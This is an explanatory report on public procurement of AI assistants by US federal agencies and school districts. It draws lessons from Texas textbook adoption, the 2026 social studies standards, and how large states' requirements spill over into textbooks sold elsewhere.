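# Standards for Public Purchases of AI Assistants in Schools and Government

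## How public bodies buy AI assistants

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a product that answers questions or carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a computer system that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. Government departments and school systems now buy assistants for officials, pupils and members of the public. With each purchase, the buyer can set conditions, such as political neutrality, disclosure by the supplier, and a way for people to challenge what the assistant produces.

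The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use. Since 2025, its OneGov programme has offered those agencies AI assistants at steep discounts. In September 2026, GSA counted roughly 3.5 million federal employees with access to AI tools through these agreements, though not everyone with access necessarily uses them. In Gallup survey results for late 2025, reported in Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, 43 percent of American public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year, and 21 percent used it daily or several times a week.

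The Defense Department runs its own portal, GenAI.mil. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, Harper (2026) quotes a senior official who said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day. The official said roughly 80,000 people there were using generative AI in early 2025. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher count in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Both counts come from Pentagon officials and are hard to reconcile, but under either one, more than half of the workforce has tried the portal.

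Schools have adopted AI about as fast but have bought less of it. *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026) reports a survey of 1,254 American school principals, conducted between December 2025 and February 2026. Ninety percent said their teachers were using AI by June 2025, compared with 6 percent three years earlier. The share of high-school pupils using AI for homework rose from 49 to 63 percent between May and December 2025, according to findings by the research organisation RAND reported in the trade outlet K-12 Dive. Yet 76 percent of the principals surveyed said their school had no licence or contract for AI tutoring.

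That question did not cover general office software with an assistant inside, which districts buy more often than teaching products. In *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026), a survey with 607 responses by CoSN, an association of school technology leaders, 53 percent of districts had an initiative to provide such software to teachers, and 41 percent had one for instructional platforms. So the principals' answers understate how much schools buy, but they do show that much of the use in schools is not covered by a contract. A contract term can bind only the supplier of an assistant that someone has bought, so it does not apply to a teacher's free personal account.

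### What an assistant consists of, and who controls it

Several layers shape the text that reaches a user, and different parties control them.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Gives the model its command of language and most of its factual knowledge | Developer |
| Later training | Uses sample answers and ratings to shape tone, caution and readiness to offer opinions | Developer; sometimes a firm further down the chain, or the public body |
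| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before the user types anything | Developer, supplier and public body can each add some |
| Filters | Block or replace certain questions or answers | Developer, supplier and public body |
| Connected documents | Supply passages from chosen files, such as a curriculum or a benefits manual, for the model to draw on | Supplier or public body |
| The user's question | Sets the topic, the wording and the earlier conversation | User |

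If a pupil asks about abortion and the assistant declines to discuss it, the cause could be the developer's later training, a filter, or a line that the district's own technology office wrote into the system prompt and forgot. The refusal can look the same in each case. The district can quickly read its own instructions, but it cannot inspect the training, and it can see the developer's instructions only if the developer agrees to show them. A buyer can change some of these layers itself, but it has to ask the supplier to change or at least explain the others.

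How much a buyer can learn by asking a supplier depends on the supplier's role. Some public bodies buy directly from the developer. *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (OpenAI, 2026), for example, announced a custom version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's portal. A public body may also buy from a reseller, a firm that holds government contracts and passes on other companies' products, or from an integrator, which builds the model into a product such as a tutoring platform or records system and often adds its own system prompt and filters. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is a memorandum on neutrality in federal contracts from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. It notes that suppliers closer to the developer generally have more information to give. A reseller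 may be willing to promise that a model is unbiased without being able to check.

Some public bodies are now integrators. CoSN found that 22 percent of districts had an initiative to research or develop custom tools, such as their own chatbots. Any slant in such tools could come partly from the district itself.

A brand name therefore identifies a product only loosely. The ChatGPT that a citizen opens at home, the Pentagon's version and a tutor that runs on the same model can differ in every layer above the training, so a test of one is weak evidence about the others.

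### How an assistant differs from a textbook

American states have long vetted teaching materials through textbook adoption, a process of official review and approval. A reviewer can read a whole textbook before approving it. Every pupil then gets the same text, and a parent who objects to a passage can cite the page.

An assistant produces each answer on demand, in response to wording that no reviewer foresaw, and two pupils who ask the same question may get different answers. Reviewers therefore cannot read everything it will say, as they could with a book, and can only judge it by its answers to a sample of questions.

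The product can also change after approval. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies. Most of the contracts were for services, in which the vendor provides the capability on a continuing basis. The report concluded that AI, unlike an ordinary product, needs ongoing assessment because AI systems, as federal statute defines them, keep learning from new data. Assistants usually change because the developer replaces the model with a newer one or somebody edits the system prompt, while the product's name stays the same.

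### Why a public purchase is different

A private customer who dislikes an assistant's politics can switch to another, but a pupil often cannot, at least during the school day. The Center on Reinventing Public Education's *Districts and AI* describes how Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a district in North Carolina, bans most AI tools, including ChatGPT, from classrooms and teachers' devices and gives access only to specific tools it has approved. Such a rule has good reasons, including privacy, but it limits pupils at school to the tools the district has chosen. Pentagon staff have more choice, since GenAI.mil now offers Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* presents this as a chance to get a second and a third opinion.

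People may also take an assistant's answers as the state's position. If a shop's assistant offers a view on immigration, customers will attribute it to the shop, but the same view on a state benefits page, under the state's seal, looks like official policy. A disclaimer helps a little, but people who come to a government site for an official answer are likely to treat whatever they read there as official.

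Officials also act on what AI assistants write. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes staff using GenAI.mil to produce official documents for legislators. A caseworker might similarly ask an assistant to summarise an applicant's file. If the summary leaves out a fact that favours the applicant, it harms someone who never used the assistant and may not know that anyone did. A private firm's staff can make the same mistake, but the firm's customers can usually go elsewhere, which nobody can do for a benefits decision or a school place.

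### Three kinds of requirement

A neutrality requirement is a contract term that sets how an AI assistant must handle contested political, moral or religious questions. For example, a school district buying an AI civics tutor might require the tutor to give the main arguments on each side when a pupil asks whether the state should ban handguns. The leading government example is a federal rule from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which since December 2025 has required agencies that buy LLMs to include contract terms requiring the models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools".

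A transparency requirement obliges the supplier or the public body to disclose how an assistant was made and later changed, including its training, instructions and test results. Just over half of the districts in the CoSN survey require educational technology vendors to provide safety information about their products, which is a modest transparency requirement. A federal office must ask for more, including a model card, in which the developer summarizes how it trained and tested the model and what risks it found.

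Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge an answer, an approval or a decision and get it corrected. A feedback button does not provide this if no one reads the messages. In a school, a parent who thinks the homework assistant has misdescribed her religion could send the answer to a named member of staff with the authority to get it fixed. In government, according to National Law Review's summary, a 2025 OMB memorandum requires agencies to offer remedies or appeals to individuals affected by AI-enabled decisions where the use counts as "high-impact".

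These requirements depend on each other. A neutrality term is hard to enforce without access to the system prompt, and a complaint about slant has little force if the contract has no neutrality term to cite.

### The steps of a purchase

A public body first identifies a need, then publishes a solicitation (an invitation to suppliers to make offers), evaluates the offers, awards a contract, manages it and decides whether to renew. Federal agencies follow these steps under detailed rules, while school districts follow them more loosely. One school technology leader complained to CoSN about supervisors who had bought a product and "did not do any research".

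The buyer defines the need by deciding who will use the assistant and for what, which determines which requirements make sense. For example, rules on abortion matter for an assistant that talks to fourteen-year-olds, but hardly for one that summarises security incidents for technical staff. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), OMB's general guidance on federal purchases of AI, directs agencies to work out early whether a system is likely to serve a high-impact use, so that they can tell bidders what documentation to supply.

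GAO found that vendors sometimes introduce AI to an agency that has stated no requirement for it. For example, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot that the vendor had offered as an extra. GAO noted that such arrangements give agencies new capabilities sooner, but warned that buying without contract terms for AI leaves an agency more exposed to unexpected costs and to "model drift", a decline in reliability over time. Schools face the same situation whenever an update adds an assistant to a product they already license.

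The solicitation is the best place to impose a requirement because suppliers are still competing, they all see the same conditions, and any that cannot comply can choose not to bid. The buyer should also say there how it will check compliance, because a bidder can promise an "unbiased" assistant without committing to anything if nobody has said what would count as bias.

Evaluation is the buyer's first real chance to check the products. It can read the disclosures and test each product with its own questions, and the federal guidance encourages agencies to test before they award a contract. Doing this well requires technical expertise. Officials working on automated decision support at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that they had struggled to establish effective evaluation factors because they had too little of it. A rural school district, which is far smaller, is unlikely to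 manage alone.

Contract terms become binding at the award, and missing terms are hard to add afterwards. The GAO report describes two cases at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Officials there could not share the output of a damage-assessment tool with state partners because they had not obtained the necessary data rights at award. For another tool, which helps communities plan for disasters, they used an existing contract to save time. That limited the AI terms they could include, and they could not require the vendor to carry out tests after the award. A school district that wants to re-test its AI tutor for political slant each school term would face the same obstacle unless its contract gave it that right.

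Contract management covers the months or years when the assistant is in use. Checking matters most at this stage, because real users start asking questions and the product starts to change. The buyer can repeat its tests, collect complaints and compare the supplier's notices of changes with what users see. It can impose almost no new requirements without the supplier's consent, so its power depends on the terms it wrote into the contract.

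Agencies can renegotiate terms when a contract comes up for renewal. OMB told them to add its neutrality terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend. Under the first OneGov deals, agencies paid as little as 47 cents to a dollar each for access to leading assistants. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the government has already lost its bargaining power because of these discounts. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote. Her reason is that staff have built their work around the tools, and undoing that would cost more than a licence from another supplier.

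The first of the new agreements addresses part of Tillipman's worry. Under the 27-month deal that GSA announced with OpenAI, which starts on October 1, 2026, agencies pay for what they use, with no minimum order or commitment to spend. An agency that objects to a change in the product can therefore stop paying for it. It would still have to move its staff and their accumulated work to something else, which was the difficulty Tillipman had in mind. A buyer that wants neutrality, disclosure or a right to re-test does better to ask for them in the first solicitation, before its staff depend on the product.

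## How state boards approve textbooks

About twenty American states, mostly in the South and West, approve textbooks at the state level, a practice called textbook adoption. In the other states, school districts choose for themselves. Texas is the most useful case because it has more than 5.5 million pupils, its elected board debates in public, and its legislature rewrote the rules in 2023 and again in 2025.

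### A book's path through the Texas system

Texas voters elect the 15 members of the State Board of Education (SBOE), who run as Republicans or Democrats. The board writes the state's curriculum standards, the Texas Essential Knowledge and Skills, which list what pupils should learn in each subject and grade. Under one new standard, third-graders must describe how Christian beliefs have helped shape American ideas about equality. Publishers write their books to meet the standards because reviewers will check whether they do.

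Each year the board invites publishers to submit materials in certain subjects. The Texas Education Agency, the state's education department, organises teams of reviewers. They check whether each product covers the standards, look for factual errors, and score its "quality" and "suitability" with rubrics the board approved. The commissioner of education, whom the governor appoints to run the agency, then makes recommendations. The board votes to put each product on an approved or rejected list, or it takes no action.

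*SBOE Recap*, from the teachers' union Texas AFT, describes the sorting at the November 2025 meeting. Of 308 reading and maths products, the agency recommended approving 217 and rejecting 45, and left 46 in the "take no action" group. Some speakers objected to recommended texts by "woke, leftist, activist authors". Motions to remove such products failed, and the board also approved a few from the "take no action" group.

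A year later the board departed from the commissioner's advice more openly. He had recommended no fine arts materials, but the board approved two sets after music teachers testified that they relied on some of the materials, according to Teach the Vote's *SBOE wraps up 2026 with action on instructional materials, mathematics standards* (2026), an article from a teachers' association.

A publisher can appeal to the board by fixing its product. Publishers on the proposed rejected list in November 2026 have until January 4, 2027 to submit revisions. The Texas State Board of Education's *Minutes* (2026) record a 13–0 vote in February to remove two of the publisher Kiddom's maths courses from the rejected list. The agenda in Texas State Board of Education's *June 23, 2026 Committee of the Full Board* (2026) included a report on whether publishers on the approved list had made the changes expected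 of them, with possible enforcement against any that had not.

Districts buy the materials. The 2023 law, House Bill (HB) 1605, offers them $40 a pupil for approved materials, plus $20 a pupil for printing state-owned materials. Districts can still use products that the board never considered or took no action on. But HB 100, a 2025 law, forbids them to use a product the board has rejected, no matter who pays for it. Texas AFT objected that some districts had taught with such products successfully for years. A decision to "take no action" is therefore much better for a publisher than a rejection.

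### California and the states without adoption

The governor appoints California's board, which adopts materials only for kindergarten through eighth grade. High schools choose their own. The state first issues a curriculum framework, a long guide to teaching the standards. Panels of teachers and subject experts then review what publishers submit. An advisory commission holds hearings and makes recommendations, and the board votes.

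Reviewers also check what California calls social content. State law requires materials to portray the contributions of women and of many ethnic and other groups, and forbids content that reflects adversely on people because of their race, sex or religion. The Thomas B. Fordham Institute, an education think tank, compared California and Texas in *The Mad, Mad World of Textbook Adoption* (2004). Both had laws against bias and stereotypes, but each state's idea of a fair book also reflected its own politics. Texas lacked California's extended guidelines but had older provisions of its own, which Commons Based Research's *Texas* quotes from the Fordham report. Books had to "emphasize patriotism and respect for recognized authority" and could not encourage "life styles deviating from generally accepted standards of society".

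Since 2013, California districts have been able to buy materials the state has not adopted, as long as the materials match the standards and most of the local reviewers are teachers. The state's list is now largely advisory. Texas districts can no longer buy materials on their state's rejected list.

In states without statewide adoption, such as New York, Illinois and Ohio, a committee of local teachers typically compares the available books and the district's elected board approves the choice. Because there is no state list, parents who dislike a book complain to people in their own community. Each district has to review books itself, though, and a small one may have nobody with the time. These states still influence what the books contain by writing curriculum standards.

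### How the Texas rules changed

In the 1970s and 1980s the best-known critics at Texas textbook hearings were Mel and Norma Gabler, a married couple from Longview. They read the proposed books closely and filed long lists of objections, some to plain mistakes and others to passages they thought undermined Christianity, parents or the country. The hearings favoured objectors because, until the early 1980s, citizens could speak against a book but not for it. The board also had its own content rules. From 1974 it required textbooks to present evolution as only one of several explanations of human origins. It dropped that rule in 1984 after the state's attorney general advised that it was unconstitutional.

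In 1995, the legislature tried to make the process more objective by allowing critics to challenge a book only for factual errors or for failing to meet the curriculum standards. In 2011, it further reduced the board's control by letting districts spend state money on books outside the adopted list.

Once objections to a book's tone or values were no longer admissible, anyone who wanted different content had good reason to try to change the standards instead. *Why Texas’ Fight Over Social Studies Standards Has National Consequences* (Schwartz, 2026) traces the fights that followed. Jeremy Stern, a historian who has reviewed state history standards for Fordham, called the 2010 version "deeply ideological" and "very openly right-wing", but considered the 2018 update a "good-faith effort" to move towards the centre. Drafts in 2022 gave more attention to diverse groups, racial injustice and LGBTQ+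 history. Conservative groups and some parents complained that the drafts sidelined Texas history and American exceptionalism, and the board postponed the revision until 2025.

Douglas and Vu (2023) report in *Texas board rejects many science textbooks over climate change messaging* that in November 2023 the board approved only five of the 12 science textbooks proposed for eighth grade, in a dispute over climate change.

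HB 1605 created the present review, which the board first used in 2024. The law expanded the review from errors and coverage to quality and suitability, introduced the payments for approved materials, provided for state-owned teaching materials, and required a state reading list. Texas AFT recalls that the law's author, Brad Buckley, had insisted that districts could keep the materials they had chosen. Two years later, HB 100 removed part of that freedom by turning a financial incentive into a prohibition. A district that treats a new approved list as a set of suggestions could find its choices restricted by a later law.

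### The social studies standards of 2026

The board voted on the postponed rewrite of social studies over the course of a year. On September 12, 2025, it voted 8–7 for a framework that gave more time to Texas and US history and less to the rest of the world. Republicans Evelyn Brooks and Pam Little joined the Democrats in opposition (Texas Tribune, 2025). In January 2026, the board approved the core topics 8–5 (FOX 4, *Despite public pushback, Texas social studies overhaul moves to next phase*, 2026).

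The standards for kindergarten to eighth grade passed 9–5 on June 26, 2026 (Cave, 2026, *SBOE approves controversial Social Studies TEKS, literary works list at June meeting*). On September 4, the Republican majority approved the high-school standards for US history, world history, geography and government. Schools will begin phasing in the changes in 2030–31, but the high-school standards won't take effect until 2033–34 (Cave, 2026, *SBOE gives final approval to controversial social studies standards*).

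Some of the arguments for the standards are largely nonpartisan. Texas pupils now study most topics in elementary school and again in middle school. Under the new plan, they will study history chronologically, from prehistory in third grade to the twentieth century in seventh, and then spend a final year on Texas and the United States. The Texas State Board of Education (2026) argued that the old approach had overwhelmed pupils with disconnected names and dates. Aaron Kinsey, the board's Republican chair, said the new order would let them trace how people, ideas and institutions influenced one another over time. Republican members also argued that pupils need to know more about their state and country.

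On religion, supporters told Schwartz that the standards reflect history and do not preach. Mandy Drogin of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, said nobody could understand America's foundation, its legal system or its morality "without referencing the Bible".

Mark Chancey, a professor of religious studies at Southern Methodist University, agreed that Christianity was important in the American founding but objected to how the standards weighed it against other influences. One third-grade standard credits Hebrew teachings with ideas of right and wrong that influenced American law, but doesn't mention Roman law or English common law, which also contributed to those ideas. The American Historical Association, the country's largest organisation of historians, complained of factual errors and said that the document played down turning points such as emancipation. Some teachers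 worried about moving the heaviest work on the Constitution from eighth grade to fifth, because elementary schools often struggle to find time for social studies.

The sharpest dispute was over Islam. High school pupils must now learn about the Prophet Muhammad's "brutal military campaigns against Jewish and Christian tribes" and that "radical Islam" motivated the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that at least three experts appointed by the board warned against the account of Muhammad. One of them, the philosopher Robert Koons, said that most nonreligious scholars find the source of the claims "not very reliable". Will Hickman, a Republican member, proposed deleting "brutal", but his Republican colleagues voted it down. Brandon Hall, who opposed the deletion, argued that it would water down history that pupils need to understand later events (KERA News, *Texas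 State Board of Education approves controversial curriculum that Muslims call discriminatory*, 2026). Muslim speakers had asked the board to include their religion's contributions, but members did not restore a standard on algebra and astronomy that they had cut in April.

### Who advised the board

A panel of nine advisers guided this revision, whereas teachers had usually led earlier ones. Almost all the advisers lacked classroom experience in Texas schools, and several were conservative activists or had close ties to such activists, according to The Texas Tribune.

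In April 2026 the board's Democrats called for an investigation into a possible conflict of interest. The public had learned from a tax filing for 2024 that the Texas Public Policy Foundation, which employs Drogin and campaigned for the standards, had paid $70,000 to a centre at Schreiner University to develop state learning standards. The Texas Tribune reported that the centre's head, the historian Donald Frazier, was one of the nine advisers. The payment does not show that anyone bought a particular standard.

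Republicans replied that advisers only recommend and that elected members decide. That is true, but it is a weaker defense if the recommendations don't reliably record what the panel thought. Kate Rogers, one of the nine advisers, told the board that some changes in the panel's document had not gone before every adviser.

### The required reading list

HB 1605 required the board to name at least one literary work for each grade. The board adopted a list of about 200 works and passages on June 26, including *Great Expectations*, the story of Adam and Eve, and the Parable of the Prodigal Son. Education Week (2026) reported that observers believe the list is the first of its kind in the nation.

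The proposal had passed a preliminary vote in April by 8–7, according to Teach the Vote's *SBOE expands state influence over classrooms with book list approval*. The Texas Tribune reports the June tally as 9–4 with two members absent, while Cave reports 9–5.

Supporters want all pupils to know the works that later writers and public figures allude to, including the Bible. A reader who has never heard of the Prodigal Son will miss a good deal in English literature. Opponents answered that the list reflects a narrow part of Texas families' culture. English teachers testified that it would take up most of a 36-week school year. The legislature has set aside no money to buy the books. Parents can withdraw a child from any of the lessons, but state officials have acknowledged that the child could still face test questions on them.

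### Bluebonnet, the state's own curriculum

The Texas Education Agency also publishes teaching materials. Its Bluebonnet Learning series covers reading and maths, and the reading lessons drew national attention for their biblical content. The board approved the series in November 2024. About one district in four reports using at least part of the reading curriculum, which reaches some 400,000 pupils. A district gets $60 a pupil for Bluebonnet, which qualifies for both payments under HB 1605 because it is state-owned, compared with $40 for a commercial product on the approved list.

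In early 2026 the agency asked the board to approve about 4,200 changes to the series. Members delayed a decision in January to look into typos, formatting errors and copyright concerns, then approved the changes 9–6 on February 25. Edison reports in *Texas education board approves 4,200 corrections in Bible-infused curriculum* (2026) that four other publishers had requested a combined 16 edits. Cave cites an estimate that replacing the printed materials will cost taxpayers $8.4 million.

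The comparison with other publishers somewhat overstates the difference. The agency said that some of the 4,200 changes were improvements teachers had suggested, not corrections of errors, and that Bluebonnet has more components than its competitors. Board members who examined the errors agreed that some were trivial. Even so, Pam Little, the board's Republican vice chair, called the work "sloppy publishing" after it had passed the state's quality review.

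The Texas Education Agency both owns Bluebonnet and organises the reviewers who judge it and its competitors. The agency's commissioner makes the recommendations. The Texas State Board of Education's *Minutes* (2026) show that Colin Dempsey, an agency official who helps to run the reviews, presented the request for changes to the board's committee. When members asked to question the people who had worked on the series, he advised against it. He also told them that the board's rules specify no accountability measures when the board finds errors in the state's own materials. The agency has since added reviewers, who may catch more mistakes, but it still runs the reviews.

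### The election of November 2026

On November 3, Democrats won three Republican seats on the board, giving them an 8–7 majority (Hovland, 2026, *Democrats Take Majority on Texas State Board of Education*). The Texas Tribune's *State Board of Education* coverage put the margin in the deciding race at fewer than 600 votes and mentioned a possible recount. When the new board meets in January 2027, it will have its first Democratic majority since 1994. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic governor-elect, may appoint a new chair, whom the state senate would have to confirm.

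The new Democratic majority could reopen the social studies standards and the reading list before either reaches a classroom. According to Edison (2026), in *Texas Dems could revisit divisive social studies, reading lessons*, how far it goes will depend on who leads the board and how its members agree to work together. Republicans could lose two of their ten votes on the 2025 framework and still pass it, but the new majority would lose an otherwise party-line vote if one Democrat defected.

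Republican legislators created the power to keep a rejected book out of every district, and from January Democrats will hold most of the votes on the board that controls it. A Democratic board could use the same suitability review to reject a history book that it thinks neglects slavery, and conservative districts could no longer use that book. Publishers need years to produce a new series, and they cannot be sure which standards will apply in 2030.

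### The case against adoption, and for it

Fordham's 2004 report argued that states should abandon textbook adoption. It said reviewers often used checklists to look for a mention of each required topic, so a book could score well while explaining little. Pressure groups on the left and right had learned to use the hearings. Publishers could lose a whole state's sales over one passage, so they removed anything likely to offend before a reviewer saw it. Publishers can continue this practice even after the rule that caused it has changed. According to Commons Based Research, by the time Texas narrowed the grounds for objection in 1995, publishers had already changed how they worked to avoid losing Texan customers.

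Fordham also found no sign that adoption had raised pupils' achievement. This is weaker evidence against adoption than it seems, because adoption states are concentrated in the South and differ from other states in income and much else, so a simple comparison of scores cannot isolate the effect of how they choose books. The argument about self-censorship is stronger, though self-censorship is hard to measure because nobody sees what publishers decide not to print.

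Defenders of state adoption argue that a small district cannot assemble panels of mathematicians and reading specialists, and that a publisher has no reason to give it a special price or rewrite a chapter for it. A state can assemble such panels and get these concessions from publishers. State approval also puts the debate over textbooks on the public record. In a state without adoption, hundreds of local committees make the same choices, and outsiders rarely hear how.

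The Texas meetings offer some support for this defence. Nearly 500 people spoke at the board's June 2026 meetings. The board reworded a draft that had listed the imprisonment of Japanese American families during the Second World War among the "contributions" to the war effort, and it added Martin Luther King Jr. to a list of civil rights leaders that had left him out. It also restored the expansion of slavery as the central cause of the Civil War. But the same public process did not remove the passage on Muhammad, even though the board's own experts opposed it. Hearings seem to be much better at correcting mistakes that nobody wants to defend than at changing anything the board's majority cares about.

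### What a buyer of AI assistants can expect

When criteria are vague, boards have to settle what they mean after publishers submit their products. At the November 2026 meeting, long after the submissions, members were still debating what percentage of the standards a product had to cover to win approval. The "suitability" criterion gives members even more discretion. A school district that asks for an "age-appropriate" or "unbiased" assistant will have the same argument after the bids arrive, unless its solicitation defines the term and sets a passing score.

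A contract that requires an assistant to follow the state's curriculum adopts every position in the state's standards, even if the contract states none of its own. A Texas history tutor would then have to present the disputed account of Muhammad as settled. If a new majority later rewrote that standard, the tutor would have to change its answer, even though the contract stayed the same. A district can limit this problem by using the standards to define which topics the assistant covers and setting separate rules for how it handles disagreement.

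Unusual requirements can also leave a buyer with few choices. Schwartz writes that South Dakota adopted social studies standards structured unlike any other state's, then had to award a contract for materials because publishers had none that fit. A state that wrote a very particular definition of neutrality for its AI assistants could face the same problem.

Bluebonnet is relevant to the districts and agencies that now build their own chatbots. An education office that writes the instructions for an AI tutor should not be the only judge of the tutor's answers, and it should accept the same tests and penalties as an outside supplier. The Texas rules were right, though, to make the agency submit every change, however small, for the board's approval. The public learned from those submissions that there were 4,200 changes. An assistant's developer can replace the whole model overnight without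 providing a similar list.

An approval system also covers only the products that go through it. The Texas Tribune reported that the SBOE raised concerns about an AI tool from Alpha School, a private-school company, and that the Texas Education Agency then helped pilot it in public school districts.

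## Whether one large buyer changes what other places get

The Texas board's decisions bind only Texas schools, but a publisher that rewrites a book for Texas may sell the same book in Ohio. Economists call it a spillover when one buyer's requirements change what suppliers offer to others. Critics of the Texas board have long assumed that this happens, and publishers have mostly denied it. Similarly, if federal agencies insist on a neutral AI assistant, a school district in Vermont may or may not get a more neutral one as a result.

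### When a publisher makes a separate edition

If a large state demands a change to a history textbook, the publisher can refuse and lose the state's business, print a separate edition for that state at extra cost, or sell the changed book everywhere and risk losing customers who dislike the change. It will print the separate edition only if doing so costs less than the sales it would otherwise lose elsewhere.

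Here is an invented example. A publisher sells $200 million of a textbook outside the large state. It expects to lose 4 percent of those sales, or $8 million, if it offers everyone the large state's version. If a separate edition costs $5 million, the publisher makes one, and the other states never see the change. If it costs $10 million, the publisher accepts the $8 million loss and every state gets the same book. (For simplicity, the example treats lost sales as lost profit.)

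The large state's own spending affects only whether the publisher complies at all, and plays no part in that comparison. In the example, a state whose business earned the publisher less than $5 million would not get its change at either price. If separate editions are cheap, a very large buyer can get exactly what it wants without affecting anyone else.

The share of sales at risk depends on the change. A few extra pages on the Alamo would bother hardly anyone in Ohio, so the publisher has little reason to remove them. A passage that Ohio's teachers consider propaganda puts far more sales at risk and can justify a separate edition. Omissions probably spread more easily than additions, because a committee may not notice that a paragraph is missing.

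Adukia and Harrison (2026), in *Separation of Church and State Curricula*, give a more formal version of this model. Publishers start with a national edition and pay a fixed cost for each state version. If state versions cost enough, the national edition will contain every topic that at least one state requires and no state forbids, which they call the "safe union". California's books can then include a topic that only Texas requires, or lose one that Texas forbids even though nobody in California objected to it.

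### How far Texas shaped other states' books

Biology textbooks are an early example, from the years when Texas restricted how they could present evolution. Between 1974 and 1977, the publisher Silver Burdett cut its biology textbook's discussion of Darwin's view of evolution from 2,750 words to 296 and deleted whole sections on fossils and geologic eras, according to Time's *Putting Darwin Back in the Dock*. The 1981 edition of a rival textbook, *Modern Biology*, had 6,000 fewer words on evolution than earlier editions, according to an advocate quoted in Education Week's *Texas Board's Darwin Vote Said Misreported* (1984). People outside Texas also objected to evolution, so the Texas rule may not explain every cut.

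In the same article, an official of the publishers' association replied that companies do not "throw away 94 percent of the market just for 6 percent". That argument works only if buyers in the other 94 percent would have refused the thinner books. California eventually did, rejecting every junior high life science book in the late 1980s because they left out evolution, according to the National Center for Science Education, which campaigns for teaching evolution. Texas began to require the topic at about the same time, and by 1995 publishers had put it back.

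Publishers sometimes described the mechanism themselves. Officials of the advocacy group People for the American Way told Education Week (1983) that publishers said they could not print an edition for Texas alone. *Texas Debates 'Open Market' For Textbooks* (Diegmueller, 1995) reported that when Texas legislators considered letting districts choose their own books, the publishers' lobbyist warned them that companies might then write for some other state. If the result did not fit the Texas curriculum, he wrote, "it will not make economic sense to the publisher to redo it".

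By 2010, when the Texas board was rewriting its social studies standards, the textbook industry maintained that large states no longer shaped the books sold elsewhere. Jay Diskey of the Association of American Publishers conceded in The Bulletin's *'Adoption' states* (2010) that large states had once got extra pages on the Gold Rush or the Alamo into national editions. But a 1994 federal law pushed many states to write their own standards, and publishers got used to printing different books for different states. Digital production also made this cheaper. In Texas Tribune's *The Textbook Myth*, the industry lobbyist David Anderson said publishers began with a core narrative, customised it for Texas and would "un-customize it for the Midwest" if the Texas version was controversial. Even Idaho, with 279,000 pupils, could get publishers to add content, according to The EDU Ledger's *Experts*.

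The industry had a reason to reassure customers outside Texas, and other evidence suggests that the change was less complete than it claimed. In 2002, eight years after the federal law, the House Research Organization, which prepares reports for the Texas House, wrote that publishers still generally considered separate versions uneconomical and usually sold the Texas, California or Florida version nationally. *Texas' Clout Over Textbooks Could Shift With Market* (Robelen, 2010) quotes Lee Wilson, who ran an educational publishing company in San Antonio. He said that a book for a big Texas or California adoption could cost tens of millions of dollars to develop and became "the bones" of what other states were offered. The article also quotes an Indiana education official who was sceptical about customisation. His state had recently reviewed maths books and found that none fully matched its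 standards.

These accounts are compatible. A publisher can rewrite the twenty pages that a state's reviewers will check and leave the other 600 alone.

The large states' share of the market doesn't settle whether they change what other places get. California, Texas and Florida accounted for 30 percent of textbook sales to schools in 1998, according to the Center for Education Reform (2001), which opposed state adoption. *Required Reading* (Schmidt 2022) put their share of publishers' school revenue at about a quarter in 2020–21. Publishers clearly still want to sell to these states, but they could do that with separate editions.

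### California's reaction in 2010

California legislators did not trust the publishers' assurances. The California Legislature's *SB 1451* (2010) stated that the Texas changes were "widely presumed" to affect textbooks nationally. According to Plural Policy's summary (2010), the bill would have required California's board of education to tell legislators about any content it thought came from the new Texas standards. Senator Leland Yee, who wrote the bill, told the Dallas Observer that budget problems had delayed California's own review and that Texas had "the only updated curricula". If he was right, the Texas standards were the obvious ones for publishers to follow.

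The Christian Post's *Bill to Protect Calif. Against 'Threat' of New Texas Ed Curriculum Vetoed* reported that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed the bill as "duplicative and unnecessary". Fensterwald (2010), in *Texas' tall tales won't pollute our texts*, agreed that California probably didn't need it, because the state had suspended its curriculum commission for four years and so was unlikely to change its history standards soon.

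The bill proves only that people feared a spillover, but that fear may have made a spillover less likely. A market analyst quoted in The EDU Ledger expected many states to ask whether a book was "the book that went to Texas". A publisher that sold the Texas version everywhere would then risk losing more sales, so it would have more reason to produce a separate edition. Texas could probably have spread its preferences further if it had argued about them less publicly.

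### What the books themselves show

Dana Goldstein, a *New York Times* reporter, read 4,800 pages of American history textbooks to compare the Texas and California versions. She described clear differences in a KPBS interview, *The History You Learn May Depend On Where You Live* (2020). California's books had new material on LGBTQ history, which state law requires, and the Texas books had none of it. Texas law calls for schools to teach the benefits of free enterprise, and the Texas books portrayed tycoons such as Andrew Carnegie more favorably. California's books explained that housing discrimination kept many Black families out of the growing suburbs in the 1950s, while the Texas books gave a more positive account of suburban growth. Publishers evidently thought separate versions were worth the money, at least for these topics.

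Adukia and Harrison found much more similarity than Goldstein did. They used software to compare the text and pictures of 261 reading, science and social studies books for third and fifth grade, dating from 1980 to 2022. Texas and California books were much more similar to each other than either was to books from conservative Christian publishers, and some pairs were nearly identical. The two findings are fairly compatible, because Goldstein looked at disputed passages in history books, whereas Adukia and Harrison measured whole books for younger children, in which disputed topics seldom appear.

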